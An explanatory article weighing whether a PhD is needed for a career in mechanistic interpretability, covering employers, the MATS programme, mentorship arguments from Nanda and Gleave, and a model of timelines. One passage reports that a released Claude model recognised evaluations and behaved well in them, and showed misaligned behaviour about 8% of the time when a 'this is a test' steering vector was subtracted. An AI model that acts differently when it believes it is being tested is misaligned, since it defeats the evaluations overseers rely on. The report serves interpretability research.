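# Whether a PhD is needed for a career in mechanistic interpretability

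## The work, the employers and the routes in

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained AI model's behaviour, mainly by studying its internal computations. It is a young branch of machine learning, and people enter it from undergraduate degrees, software jobs, other sciences and PhD programmes. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team in the field and has no graduate degree, argues that a PhD is often not the best choice, while others consider it the best training for anyone who wants to set their own research direction. Whether to do a PhD first depends largely on what the work involves, who funds it and how people get into the field.

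### What the researchers do

Developers of AI models design a training process, which then sets the millions or billions of numbers (parameters) that make up the model. A company can therefore own a very capable model without knowing how it arrives at its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. It distinguishes this from building models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees, and from explaining one decision at a time. By the paper's standard, researchers understand a mechanism when they can use that knowledge to predict what the model will do on new inputs, or to change it. One of the paper's examples is a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier transform, which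 represents numbers as waves. Nobody had designed that method, and researchers worked it out only afterwards.

A beginner's exercise on GPT-2 Small gives a fair idea of a day's work. OpenAI released this language model, which has about 124 million parameters, in 2019. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, called activations. Each of the model's twelve layers updates these numbers by adding to them.

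The researcher has a larger model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs all 64 through GPT-2 Small and records the activations at a middle layer. The first token of each prompt stays out of the calculation, because its activations are often abnormally large. Averaging then gives one list of 768 numbers for the happy prompts, m_happy, and one for the sad prompts, m_sad. The difference between them is a "steering vector":

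v = m_happy − m_sad

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being short English sentences, largely cancels out. Next the researcher lets GPT-2 Small continue some neutral prompts and, at the same middle layer, replaces each token's activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. At α = 0 the model writes as usual. Another language model rates every continuation for happiness, and the researcher plots the average rating against α. If the vector works, the rating climbs as α rises, up to the point where the push is so strong that the text falls apart.

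That plot may take an hour or two. The researcher spends the rest of the day testing whether the result holds up. A random vector of the same length might work just as well. The happy prompts might have been mostly about holidays, so that the model is now writing about beaches. Putting a cheerful sentence in front of the prompt might work better than any vector. If the result passes all these tests, it still shows only that adding v makes the text happier. To explain how the model gets from its input to a tone, the researcher would have to find out which earlier layers produce this direction in the activations and which later layers respond to it.

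### Easy to start, harder to finish

The steering exercise involves no training, whereas much of machine learning research involves training large models, which takes money and weeks of waiting. GPT-2 Small is free to download and can run on a remote graphics processor through a web browser. Free software libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight let a researcher read and edit activations in a few lines of code, and the ARENA course teaches the standard techniques through coding exercises. Companies also release tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) presented an Anthropic method for turning activations into readable descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. Most small experiments finish within hours, so a newcomer can notice a mistake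 and try again several times in a day.

Those quick cycles teach people to write, run and interpret experiments. They are much worse at teaching research taste, good judgement about which problems, experiments and directions are worth pursuing, because it may take months to discover that a problem was a bad choice. Writing a few hundred lines of code in a notebook also doesn't prepare people for a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), where hundreds of people change the same large codebase and researchers have to write code that others can maintain. People usually learn that by working in such a codebase. More ambitious projects also cost more, and a full project on a large model can use thousands of dollars of computing a month.

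### What a PhD involves, and which jobs it leads to

A PhD student works under a supervisor, usually a professor, and writes a thesis of original research that other academics examine. In machine learning, the thesis is often several published papers with an introduction around them. American programmes usually take five or six years, begin with courses, and accept people straight from a bachelor's degree. British programmes take three or four years and start with research almost immediately. In much of continental Europe, students need a master's degree first and then spend three to five years on the doctorate, in several countries as salaried employees of the university. Funded students elsewhere typically receive a stipend and pay no tuition, often in return for teaching or working on the supervisor's grants. The supervisor matters a great deal because they typically influence the student's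 topic, funding and reference letters.

How much the degree matters depends on the job. Professors hire and supervise doctoral students, and universities very rarely give that job to anyone without a doctorate. Research engineers build the tools and run the experiments, so employers look first at their code. Research scientists are expected to contribute ideas and papers, though at many companies the engineer and scientist jobs overlap heavily.

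"Research lead" describes a person's work more than their formal job title. A lead generates and selects research ideas and decides how to respond to results, while a research contributor mainly carries out ideas set by others. Research scientists and engineers may be either. Someone can be well qualified to contribute after a year and still be years away from leading, so advice for one kind of work can be bad for the other.

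### Who employs them

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully decomposing models into understandable parts. It now puts more effort into work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, and tracing the causes of unwanted actions. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The latest sign of OpenAI's work in the field is a job advertisement from March, OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026). Although the title is only "researcher", the job is a research lead's, since the person hired would "develop and carry out a research plan" on a team that studies models' internal representations.

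Goodfire, one of the smaller employers, is built around interpretability. Its recent paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's individual neurons are easier to describe than researchers had long assumed. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, so someone who joins a small firm may end up working for a large one.

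Transluce is a nonprofit research lab with a wider remit. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes sending staff into OpenAI for six weeks to review the company's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. The staff will read written reasoning and transcripts, so a job of this kind may involve little work on activations. Goodfire is also among the four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

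The UK government's AI Security Institute had an interpretability team in September 2025 but was not hiring for it then. Universities have many interpretability groups, and Sharkey and colleagues include researchers from Northeastern, Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv University as well as from companies.

### Four ways in

One way in is a PhD, ideally with a supervisor who already works on interpretability. Another is a mentoring programme, a short full-time or part-time scheme in which a newcomer does a research project under a mentor. A third is direct hire, where an employer takes on someone with a record in software engineering or another science and lets them learn on the job. The new hire gets a salary, colleagues and practice in a large codebase from the first week, but the team's priorities will usually decide the project.

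The last option is independent research, which people do in the evenings or fund with savings or a grant. MATS, the best-known mentoring programme in AI safety, lists Coefficient Giving, Manifund and the Foresight Institute among the funders that may support it. Independent researchers choose their own questions and publish when they like, but nobody is responsible for telling them when a project has stopped working.

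These routes, including a PhD, can be combined. MATS takes undergraduates, PhD students, recent PhD graduates and senior people from industry. It recommends a master's or PhD in AI safety with a strong supervisor as one way to strengthen an application. Someone might teach themselves for three months, join a programme, and then decide whether to start a doctorate.

### How MATS works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a philanthropically funded nonprofit that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors from the frontier labs and elsewhere. According to MATS, fellows work full-time on a research project, attend workshops and talks, and work more independently as the program goes on. Each fellow also has a research manager.

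MATS next opens applications on 17 December 2026, for a summer 2027 round that runs from 1 June to 20 August. It offers a $19,200 stipend, travel, free housing and food, and $24,000 of computing. The stipend comes to $6,400 a month, the same as in the winter 2027 round. For that round, MATS set a computing limit of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. In the autumn 2026 round, MATS paid $5,000 a month for ten weeks.

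Three months is a short time to learn research, so the option to stay longer matters. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months with continued mentorship, computing and a stipend of $7,680 a month, and MATS reports that more than 80% of those who apply for the extension succeed. A fellow who takes the full extension gets about fifteen months of paid research, still less than half of a short British PhD. In August 2026 MATS also announced a Residency, which at its longest begins to resemble a doctorate without the thesis. It supports researchers for 6 to 24 months while they work on a research agenda, meaning a set of connected questions and a reason for pursuing them.

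MATS is difficult to get into. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 round. Of these, 804 reached the stage at which mentors review candidates for their own projects, 189 were ranked by at least one mentor, and 126 (5.7% of the total) received offers. Among the 1,683 people who selected the Empirical track, which includes experimental interpretability, 107 received an offer.

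No rule requires a degree. MATS now gives applicants to its Empirical track standard tests of research taste and technical skill before mentors consider them. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection and found that interpretability mentors in the summer 2026 round gave particular weight to mathematics and research skills, though Nanda chooses fellows through a separate process. Across three earlier cohorts, the information in people's applications accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their work, so rejected applicants have some reason not to take the decision too seriously.

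### Three questions in one

Job advertisements and hiring records give some evidence of whether employers will turn down applicants without a PhD. OpenAI's 2026 advertisement for a *Researcher* lists "a Ph.D. or research experience" among its requirements, so at least one frontier lab is open to applicants without one.

Hiring records cannot show whether a doctorate is the best training, because a company may well hire people without the degree who would have become better researchers with it.

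Someone who asks whether they need a PhD may want to know whether it is worth the years, the lost income and the limited choice of city. The answer depends on what else they could be doing. Even if a doctorate is the best training there is, it could be a poor choice for someone with an offer from a good team today. It could also suit a person who wants to spend four years on a question that no company would fund, even if no job outside a university requires the degree.

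## Neel Nanda's argument that a PhD is often unnecessary

Nanda argues that a newcomer needs to work closely with a better researcher, and that a PhD is only one way to arrange that. He made the case in September 2025, in written advice to newcomers and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He was 26 and had worked on interpretability for about four years, first at Anthropic and then at Google DeepMind. When the interviewer asked how he had got so far so early, he said it was mostly luck, then joked that skipping a PhD had mattered most, because it would have wasted five years. More seriously, he thinks a PhD is definitely right for some people and often a bad idea for the rest.

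### The person matters more than the institution

Nanda argues that learning to do research depends above all on mentorship, which can come from a PhD supervisor, a manager at a company or a mentor on a programme such as MATS. Supervisors and managers differ so much that, in his view, the choice of person usually matters more than the choice between a university and a company. Because a PhD also has drawbacks, he thinks anyone who can find a good mentor without one should seriously consider that option.

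Nanda puts mentorship first because research taste is slow to develop alone. He compares the learner to a neural network, which needs plenty of good training data. Someone working alone gets only a few data points a year on how to choose a project. An experienced mentor already has that judgement and can apply it in minutes. The newcomer can rely on the mentor's judgement at first, then learn to imitate it by predicting what the mentor will say before each meeting and checking the prediction afterwards.

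In Nanda's account, a mentor first supplies research ideas, so the beginner can skip the hardest skill, coming up with them, and practise the others. The mentor helps choose between experiments, points out papers the beginner has missed, and presses for a change of direction when a project isn't working. Nanda considers this last task one of the most valuable things he does as a mentor. A mentor also looks for flaws in the results that the beginner is too close to the work to see. Later, the mentor helps with the write-up and can vouch for the beginner to employers.

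Nanda takes on about eight MATS fellows every six months or so, puts them into pairs, and meets each pair for 90 minutes a week to discuss their shared project. He often doesn't read their code. The meetings total 18 hours per pair over a twelve-week programme, and he reports that the typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference.

However, those 18 hours go to an unusual group of people. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they had learned. He planned to take about 32 of them into a five-week online phase, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and then about eight into the main programme. He judges applicants by their work rather than their CVs, and five of his eight fellows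 in an earlier round had very little experience of interpretability. But he looks for people who can already work fairly independently, so his fellows' success doesn't show that 90 minutes a week would be enough for a typical beginner.

Nanda's claim that individual mentors differ more than academia and industry do is plausible, but he bases it mainly on what he has seen and has no measurements to support it. Some data from MATS fits the claim. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), the information in people's applications left most of the variation in mentors' later ratings unexplained. MATS attributes much of this unexplained variation to things that happen after selection, such as the fit between mentor and fellow and the choice of project. However, the analysis didn't measure those things, and some of the variation may only reflect that some mentors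 rate more generously than others.

If he is right, applicants should research supervisors more than institutions. He advises them to talk privately to a supervisor's current students, and to stay away if the students say bad things, even if the supervisor has a good reputation. He says the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they have the least time.

### Three months of teaching yourself

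Nanda doesn't think newcomers should wait for a mentor before they start. His training plan has three stages:

1. **Basics, for at most a month of full-time work.** The learner builds a small language model from scratch, practises the standard techniques and reads a few papers. Nanda wants people to move on before they feel ready.
2. **Small projects, for two to four weeks.** Each takes between one and five days, and the learner expects to throw most of them away. Choosing an original question doesn't matter yet.
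3. **Research sprints of one or two weeks.** After each sprint the learner reviews what happened and moves to a new project, unless the current one is going very well. The best sprints grow into full projects, which the learner writes up in public.

Someone could reach the third stage in about two months. By then they would know whether they enjoy the work, which is worth finding out before committing to several years of it, and they might have a write-up to show potential mentors. Nanda suggests writing to a paper's first author, who usually did most of the work, rather than to the senior researchers listed last. It's better to ask a stranger for a short conversation about a paper than for mentorship.

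The plan prepares people for independent research, and often for work in academic groups. Nanda warns that it doesn't give them the engineering experience most companies expect.

### What he counts against a PhD, and for it

Nanda lists four costs:

- **Lost years.** A student spends four to six years that could have gone on directly relevant experience in an industry lab.
- **Publication incentives.** The pressure to publish discourages people from admitting the limitations of their work.
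- **Uneven supervision.** A bad supervisor can make a student's life miserable. Nanda has heard of some who try to delay their students' graduation to keep their labour for longer.
- **Pay and location.** The pay is generally terrible, and the only places on offer may be in a city or country where the student doesn't want to live.

The first and last of these are hard to dispute for anyone with a good job offer. The other two also apply, to some extent, outside universities. Nanda's own fellows try to produce a conference paper within months, and he tells newcomers that public research is their best credential, so they must feel some of the same pressure to publish. And if managers vary as much as supervisors do, a bad boss is a risk everywhere. The main difference is that a bad supervisor can do more harm in a PhD, because the student usually stays longer and depends on one person for so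 much.

Nanda grants that a PhD has two benefits. PhD students can have a great deal of autonomy, including the freedom to spend years on a niche question that no company would fund. They also practice setting a research agenda, a skill he considers crucial and harder to learn in industry, where managers often choose the direction. He told 80,000 Hours that the field still needs more people with this skill, and that some researchers he respects recommend a PhD for this reason. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan go further in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, arguing that a PhD should be the default for most people.

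Nanda's case is strongest for people who want to become research contributors, since they can learn to run good experiments in many places. It is weaker for future research leads, who need practice in a skill he concedes PhDs often teach better. Even for them, he cautions that academic freedom often comes with little support, and that some people thrive on this while others do badly.

### The view from someone who left

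A former PhD student in Germany makes a similar case in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, and adds that people inside AI companies hear which safety problems are urgent and can put their solutions to use. Academics often have to guess which problems are urgent, and they lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that some research requires. This matters less for interpretability than for much other work on AI. A commenter on the post says researchers in the field can do good work on smaller models.

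The former student also points out that the freedom isn't guaranteed. Some professors hire a student for a specific project they have won a grant for, and others reject most of their students' ideas. Such a PhD has most of the drawbacks Nanda lists and may have neither of the benefits.

But the post also shows a gap in Nanda's argument. He compares a PhD with good mentorship elsewhere, which many people can't get. The former student accepts that jobs in AI safety are hard to get, that reasonably good PhD programmes are often easier to enter, and that several years of stable employment can solve a visa problem. Another commenter calls a PhD the easiest research funding to get for someone without a PhD, and notes that students can join fellowships along the way. MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of its applicants for summer 2026. For many of the others, the realistic alternative to a PhD may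 have been working alone, which the former student describes as very risky.

### Mental health

Nanda, speaking to 80,000 Hours, repeated a blog's claim that PhDs are a bigger burden on public health than sexually transmitted diseases. Better evidence comes from *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024), which used prescription records for all of Sweden's PhD students. Before starting, future students used psychiatric medication at about the same rate as other highly educated people. The rate then rose each year, and by the fifth year it was about 40% higher than before the PhD. It fell after that, around the time students typically finish.

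The researchers tracked people from before they enrolled, so the rise can't simply mean that anxious or depressed people are more likely to apply. But the increase is relative, so if 5 students in 100 took medication beforehand, a 40% rise would make it 7. Prescription records also leave out anyone who never sees a doctor. Swedish PhD students are generally salaried employees, so the figure may not apply in countries where students live on a small stipend.

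The study supports Nanda's worry about PhDs but does not show that his alternatives are better. He warns applicants that some people find the competition in his online phase very stressful. Independent researchers lack colleagues and a secure income.

### Leaving before the end

Nanda's advice to people already doing a PhD is more radical than his advice to applicants. He thinks it's a mistake for them to assume they need to finish. If the point of a PhD is to learn, the best time to leave isn't necessarily the official end date.

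Nanda suggests that students look seriously at their other options at least every six months, apply for a few, and be willing to leave if they find something better, even after accounting for the drawbacks of switching. Many can take a year's leave of absence first and return if the new job disappoints them. If students can get a research job at a serious organisation and expect to learn more there than by staying, he sees that as a sign that the PhD has already served its purpose. He has acted on this view himself by persuading Josh Engels to drop out and join his team.

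The former student in Germany had committed from the beginning to reassess after a while and leave if the PhD was no longer right. When the time came, the student was unhappy and unproductive, no longer believed the work mattered, and left. The early commitment made a painful decision easier. The author says leaving turned out very well, though people who regret leaving may be less inclined to write a post about it.

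Nanda's reasoning holds for people who want skills, but not for those who want to be professors, because universities require a completed PhD. People who leave early may also miss the part of the PhD that Nanda values most, the chance to run their own research agenda.

### Does a good paper count wherever its author wrote it?

Leaving a PhD early, or never starting one, makes sense only if employers will accept other proof of ability. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a paper is "kind of a portable credential". He said that if the work is good and people have enough time to realise it, they don't care whether the author was at a prestigious university or working alone. But he admitted that a PhD from a prestigious lab makes people more likely to spend that time, so the degree can help even where no employer requires it.

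The evidence from MATS is mixed. In one summary of its selection data, publication record is the most consistent signal across cohorts. A more detailed analysis compared applications with mentors' later ratings in three cohorts, using 55 to 67 fellows from each. It found that no feature, including level of education, was a strong predictor in all three. The samples included only accepted fellows, which tends to hide differences that would be obvious among all applicants.

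Papers have also become much easier to produce since Nanda gave his advice. arXiv, where machine learning researchers usually post their papers, has tightened its submission rules because of AI.

When AI can run many of the experiments and draft the text, an employer learns less about an unknown author from their paper. Someone still has to read a paper closely to recognize that it is excellent, and as papers become easier to write, more of them compete for the same readers. This hurts independent researchers most, since they have nothing else to attract a reader's attention.

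References probably gain the most from the change. A mentor who has met someone every week for months knows which ideas were that person's own and how they reacted when a result didn't hold up. Nanda thinks ordinary references are mostly useless, especially in the United States, because referees exaggerate so much, but he makes an exception for referees whom the employer knows and trusts. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations carried more weight in selection than any other type, though they were only modestly related to how mentors rated people afterwards. Both a PhD supervisor with the right contacts and a mentor on a three-month programme can write such a reference.

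The case for degrees is weaker. A doctorate shows that someone persisted for years and could defend their work to examiners, which is harder to fake than a paper. But many machine learning theses are largely collections of papers, so papers that take little effort to produce devalue theses too. Employers can also test people directly. Nanda encourages applicants to use AI in his 12-hour task because he wants to see how well they do research with the tools they would really have. But scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings, even though they helped predict who got into MATS.

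### How much weight to give his advice

Nanda says he is biased. He has no PhD and believes his career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get one, though nobody can test that belief. He also has an interest as an employer, since he recruits the kind of people he advises to leave PhD programs.

Nanda attributes his own career mostly to luck. He finished his undergraduate degree with an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, took a year out for three internships in AI safety, and became roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. He says that in a field that small, people can quickly become some of the most experienced in the world for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. He joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an ordinary researcher and took over the team when its lead stepped down a few months later. Newcomers now have better courses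 and more programmes than he did, but far more competition.

Nanda told listeners to take his general advice with "a mountain of salt", and warned that people tend to seize on advice to do more of what they already overdo. A student who is already impatient with university should probably be more suspicious of his argument than one who has never thought of leaving.

Nanda is more confident in his claims about learning research because he has watched so many people do it. According to his MATS mentor profile for the winter 2027 round (*Neel Nanda*), he has worked with about 60 fellows. But they all chose interpretability and got through a demanding selection process, and he can't know how they would have done with a good PhD supervisor.

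## The argument that a doctorate builds independent researchers

Adam Gleave runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI and has a PhD, which he enjoyed. He agrees with Nanda that people learn research largely from mentors, but he reaches the opposite conclusion because he thinks that most people who want to lead research have no better way to get several years of mentorship than a PhD.

### What the years are for

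Gleave considers research leads among the scarcest people in AI safety. A lead needs their own research agenda, and he estimates that learning to develop a good one typically takes about five years. People can only learn this by working on many projects, trying out ideas and seeing which ones fail.

Like Nanda, Gleave thinks a mentor's quick judgement speeds this up. If testing an idea takes six months, a student who brings a new idea to every weekly meeting hears about 26 judgements in the time it would take to test one. He advises students to ask other professors and senior students for their judgements too. When students start to disagree with their supervisor, he sees it as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

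A PhD also gives students the freedom to try research that may fail. They usually have funding for three to five years, which Gleave thinks is enough to try at least two ambitious, risky agendas. Nanda accepts that engineers in companies often don't get this chance.

A PhD differs from a mentoring programme mainly in length. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every two weeks. That adds up to at least 130 hours over five years, while each of Nanda's pairs gets 18 hours in twelve weeks. But students clearly spend much of a PhD on things other than setting a research agenda. A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience guessed that developing and evaluating research programmes takes up less than 1% of a student's working time, though that is probably too low for a field with such quick experiments.

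### Where Gleave gives ground

Gleave doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. He advises future research contributors to become research engineers on a great team, where they will more quickly learn to build and run experiments. Even future research leads may benefit from a year or two of this before a PhD, though they will take a large pay cut when they start the degree.

Gleave's main objection to independent research is that feedback comes slowly without a mentor, but he also concedes that in mechanistic interpretability "this may be only a modest cost". This removes much of his case against working alone in the field, but not all of it. Quick experiments do little to teach research taste, and he thinks working alone is bad for almost everyone's motivation.

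A PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will succeed, but he also admits that it does little to help them judge whether success would matter for safety. He suggests they make up for this with internships, AI safety conferences and time in shared offices, so even his ideal student needs some of what MATS provides.

Gleave wrote in 2024 that he would welcome better ways to train research leads. The MATS Residency could become one, but it is very new.

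### Good and bad habits

One commenter thought Gleave had missed the most important objection, which was that many PhDs teach bad methods, encourage writing that sounds clever at the expense of clarity, and sometimes give students a reason to commit fraud. The commenter argued that anyone who can't find an honest and careful supervisor would learn more about research in almost any other job.

Gleave agreed that such labs exist and that applicants should avoid them. But he replied that even without a stellar supervisor, a PhD instils habits that he often finds missing in AI safety researchers who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring:

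- **Baselines.** The researcher compares a new method with a simple alternative, such as a cheerful prompt instead of a steering vector.
- **Repeated runs.** The researcher runs the experiment several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, to check that the result wasn't luck.
- **Confidence intervals.** The researcher reports a range of plausible values along with the single best estimate.

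Interpretability researchers have learned the value of baselines from past mistakes. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount the history of probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. Without proper comparisons, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Academics who study language models had noticed this by about 2019 and designed better tests.

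Many later arrivals didn't know this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that developed separately. Academics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, had been publishing analyses of neural language models since about 2016. The people who called their work "mechanistic" mostly came from outside that field, and many came because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe. MATS became one of the main ways into their community. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. When they began to publish at academic conferences, the older community complained that they were rediscovering known results.

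Saphra and Wiegreffe work in academia, but they credit the newcomers with making the field popular and bringing in money. Their history gives Gleave some support, because a supervisor who knows the older literature can save a student months of rediscovering old results. However, a good mentor elsewhere could pass on the same reading list, and learning to use a baseline doesn't take five years. Gleave also says he has seen plenty of students turn out fine under flawed supervisors, but he admits he can't tell how much of this is due to the PhD, since universities had already selected strong applicants. Nanda's evidence from his own fellows has the same problem.

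### Applying to keep the option open

Bilal Chughtai made a narrower argument in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (November 2024). He wrote mainly for people who had just finished MATS or a similar programme and had no firm plans, and he advised them to apply so that they could decide later. He took no strong position on whether people with other good offers should do a PhD.

Many PhD applications are due in mid-December for the following autumn, so anyone who misses a round has to wait another year. Chughtai estimated that applying takes a few days to a few weeks and costs about $80 per application. Successful applicants can still turn the place down months later. If they have no job by then, he thinks a PhD is usually better than independent research, since it offers steadier funding, computing and collaborators, with about as much freedom.

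Reference letters are the hardest part of a PhD application to arrange quickly, but someone who has just finished MATS can ask their mentor for one. Nanda, who gave feedback on Chughtai's draft, later advised readers on how to get letters at short notice, and one reader replied that his comment had persuaded them to apply. Another commenter said the UK's Centres for Doctoral Training in AI, which are funded PhD programmes, accept about 10% of applicants.

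Chughtai had followed this advice. He had applied the year before, received several good offers, and wrote that he was excited about doing a PhD but might still not do one. In January 2025, the paper by Sharkey and colleagues listed him at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. His LessWrong post list shows that by that December he was co-writing the Google DeepMind team's posts, and his FAR.AI profile lists Google DeepMind as his affiliation. It is unclear whether he turned the PhD offers down or started one and left. Either way, applying didn't stop him from taking a lab job. He already had about a year of experience when he applied, though, so he probably needed the fallback less than many of his readers do.

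### What the years cost

Whether the training is worth the time depends partly on how soon AI changes the world so much that today's research stops mattering. Gleave writes that becoming a research lead looks unattractive to anyone who expects this within five years, because the training would take all of that time. Someone who expects it in ten years would have about five left to use the skill.

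A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose someone has T years of useful work left and would produce 1 unit of research a year by going straight into a job. A PhD takes n years. The student produces f units a year during it and m units a year afterwards. If T is longer than the PhD, the totals are:

Direct route: T

PhD: fn + m(T − n)

As long as m is greater than 1, the PhD wins when

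T > n(m − f)/(m − 1)

If a five-year PhD doubles later output (n = 5, m = 2) and the student produces nothing useful during it (f = 0), the PhD leads to more total output than a job only when T is more than 10 years. If the student is 70% as productive during the PhD as they would have been in a job (f = 0.7), the threshold falls to 6.5 years.

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, warned against planning on a single date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then gave July 2027 as their median date, but put only a 7% chance on that year. They gave a 41% chance to dates after January 2029, more than six years away, and a 9% chance that the forecast's conditions had already been met. Assuming they had not,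 the chance of having more than six years left was 41/91, or 45%. Lawsen concluded that, on these figures, a six-year delay would keep about 45% of a career's value, so it would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact. Someone who treated the median as a deadline would have thought the delay worthless.

The model shows why the spread matters. With f = 0 and m = 2, the average totals are:

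| Useful years left (T) | PhD | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 or 12, equal chance | 7 | 8 |
| Certainly 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 or 16, equal chance | 11 | 9 |

The direct route gains 1 unit for every extra year, so only the average of T matters. The PhD produces nothing if T is five years or less and gains 2 units for every year after that, so a long T adds more to its total than a short T takes away. If T could be either 4 or 12 years, the direct route still produces more on average, but the PhD produces more if T could be either 2 or 16.

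Commenters on Gleave's post had a similar argument. One pointed out that AI which arrives "within" ten years could arrive next year, and concluded that people who expect AI within ten years should start research as soon as possible. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every future, and that being useful in half of them might be enough if a PhD tripled the quality of someone's work. With m = 3, the PhD comes out ahead by 10.5 to 8 if T is equally likely to be 4 or 12. But neither commenter gave evidence for the value of m.

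The model also gives a year of work the same value whenever it is done. A commenter on Lawsen's post argued that a year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years, because the field is growing and later researchers build on earlier results. Even a much smaller decline in value can reverse the model's result. If T is certainly 12, the PhD wins by 14 to 12 when all years count equally, but loses by about 6.2 to 7.2 when each year's work is worth 10% less than the previous year's. Lawsen replied that some work becomes more valuable later, since people will better understand what AGI looks like and a field full of beginners will need more research leads.

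In interpretability, f should be well above zero, because students can run useful experiments almost from the start. Lawsen sees a PhD as closer to a junior research job than to more years of school, though coursework in American programs may take up much of the first year or two. The value of f depends just as much on the student's best alternative. For someone with an offer from a strong lab team, 0.7 may be too high. For someone who would otherwise work alone on short grants, f could be above 1, in which case the PhD is the better choice in this model however short the future is.

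### What university groups contribute

A PhD student also joins a research group, and some groups build tools that the whole field uses. David Bau's group at Northeastern University develops the nnsight library and runs a service that lets people use it on models too large for their own computers. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF* that just running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread across many devices.

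With nnsight, a researcher writes a few lines of ordinary code that specify which activations to read or change. The library converts the code into instructions and sends them to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded on shared machines. NDIF carries out the instructions while the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked for. Many people can use the same copy of a model at once, so a student doesn't need the hardware or engineering skill to run their own.

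The US National Science Foundation funded the project with $9 million, and its grant announcement described this kind of access as "currently unavailable in academia". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%. That count is now two years old. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports that more than 100 universities and labs use the service, but the largest model it advertises, Llama-3.1-405B, dates from 2024.

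NDIF also can't give researchers access to models whose developers keep the parameters secret, which rules out some of the most useful work. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests because it had become good at recognising them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test", made from a single pair of prompts, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. A first-year PhD student could make such a vector, but couldn't have applied it to that model without access to its parameters.

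In *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, Bau's group describes nnsight as a way to let outsiders study a large model's internals without giving them its parameters. This would address a company's fear of losing its model, but the company would still have to agree.

Universities also train people the labs later hire. Josh Engels, the student Nanda persuaded to leave his PhD, had worked on mechanistic interpretability in Max Tegmark's group at MIT and, according to his MATS profile, now works on post-training and alignment stress testing at Google DeepMind. Professors leave too, and one commenter on Gleave's post worried that the academics willing to supervise AI safety students were "evaporating into industry positions". Applicants therefore have reason to ask whether a supervisor plans to stay.

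### Who will still try to understand whole models?

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team announced that its main goal was no longer complete reverse engineering, the attempt to work out everything a model computes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that progress had been disappointing and that it now preferred problems with a clear test of success. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking activations into separate, readable features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the autoencoders were good for suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for. After about two weeks of open-ended exploration, the team now aims to stop and look for a task that would show whether it has found anything.

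A PhD student can explore for much longer than that. Bau defended this kind of work at a conference workshop that same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability with glassmaking in Galileo's time, when craftsmen made spectacles and Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky with no practical purpose. A reader objected that Galileo had been trying to settle a major scientific debate. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the post. The example therefore supports spending years on a well-chosen question more than it supports undirected exploration.

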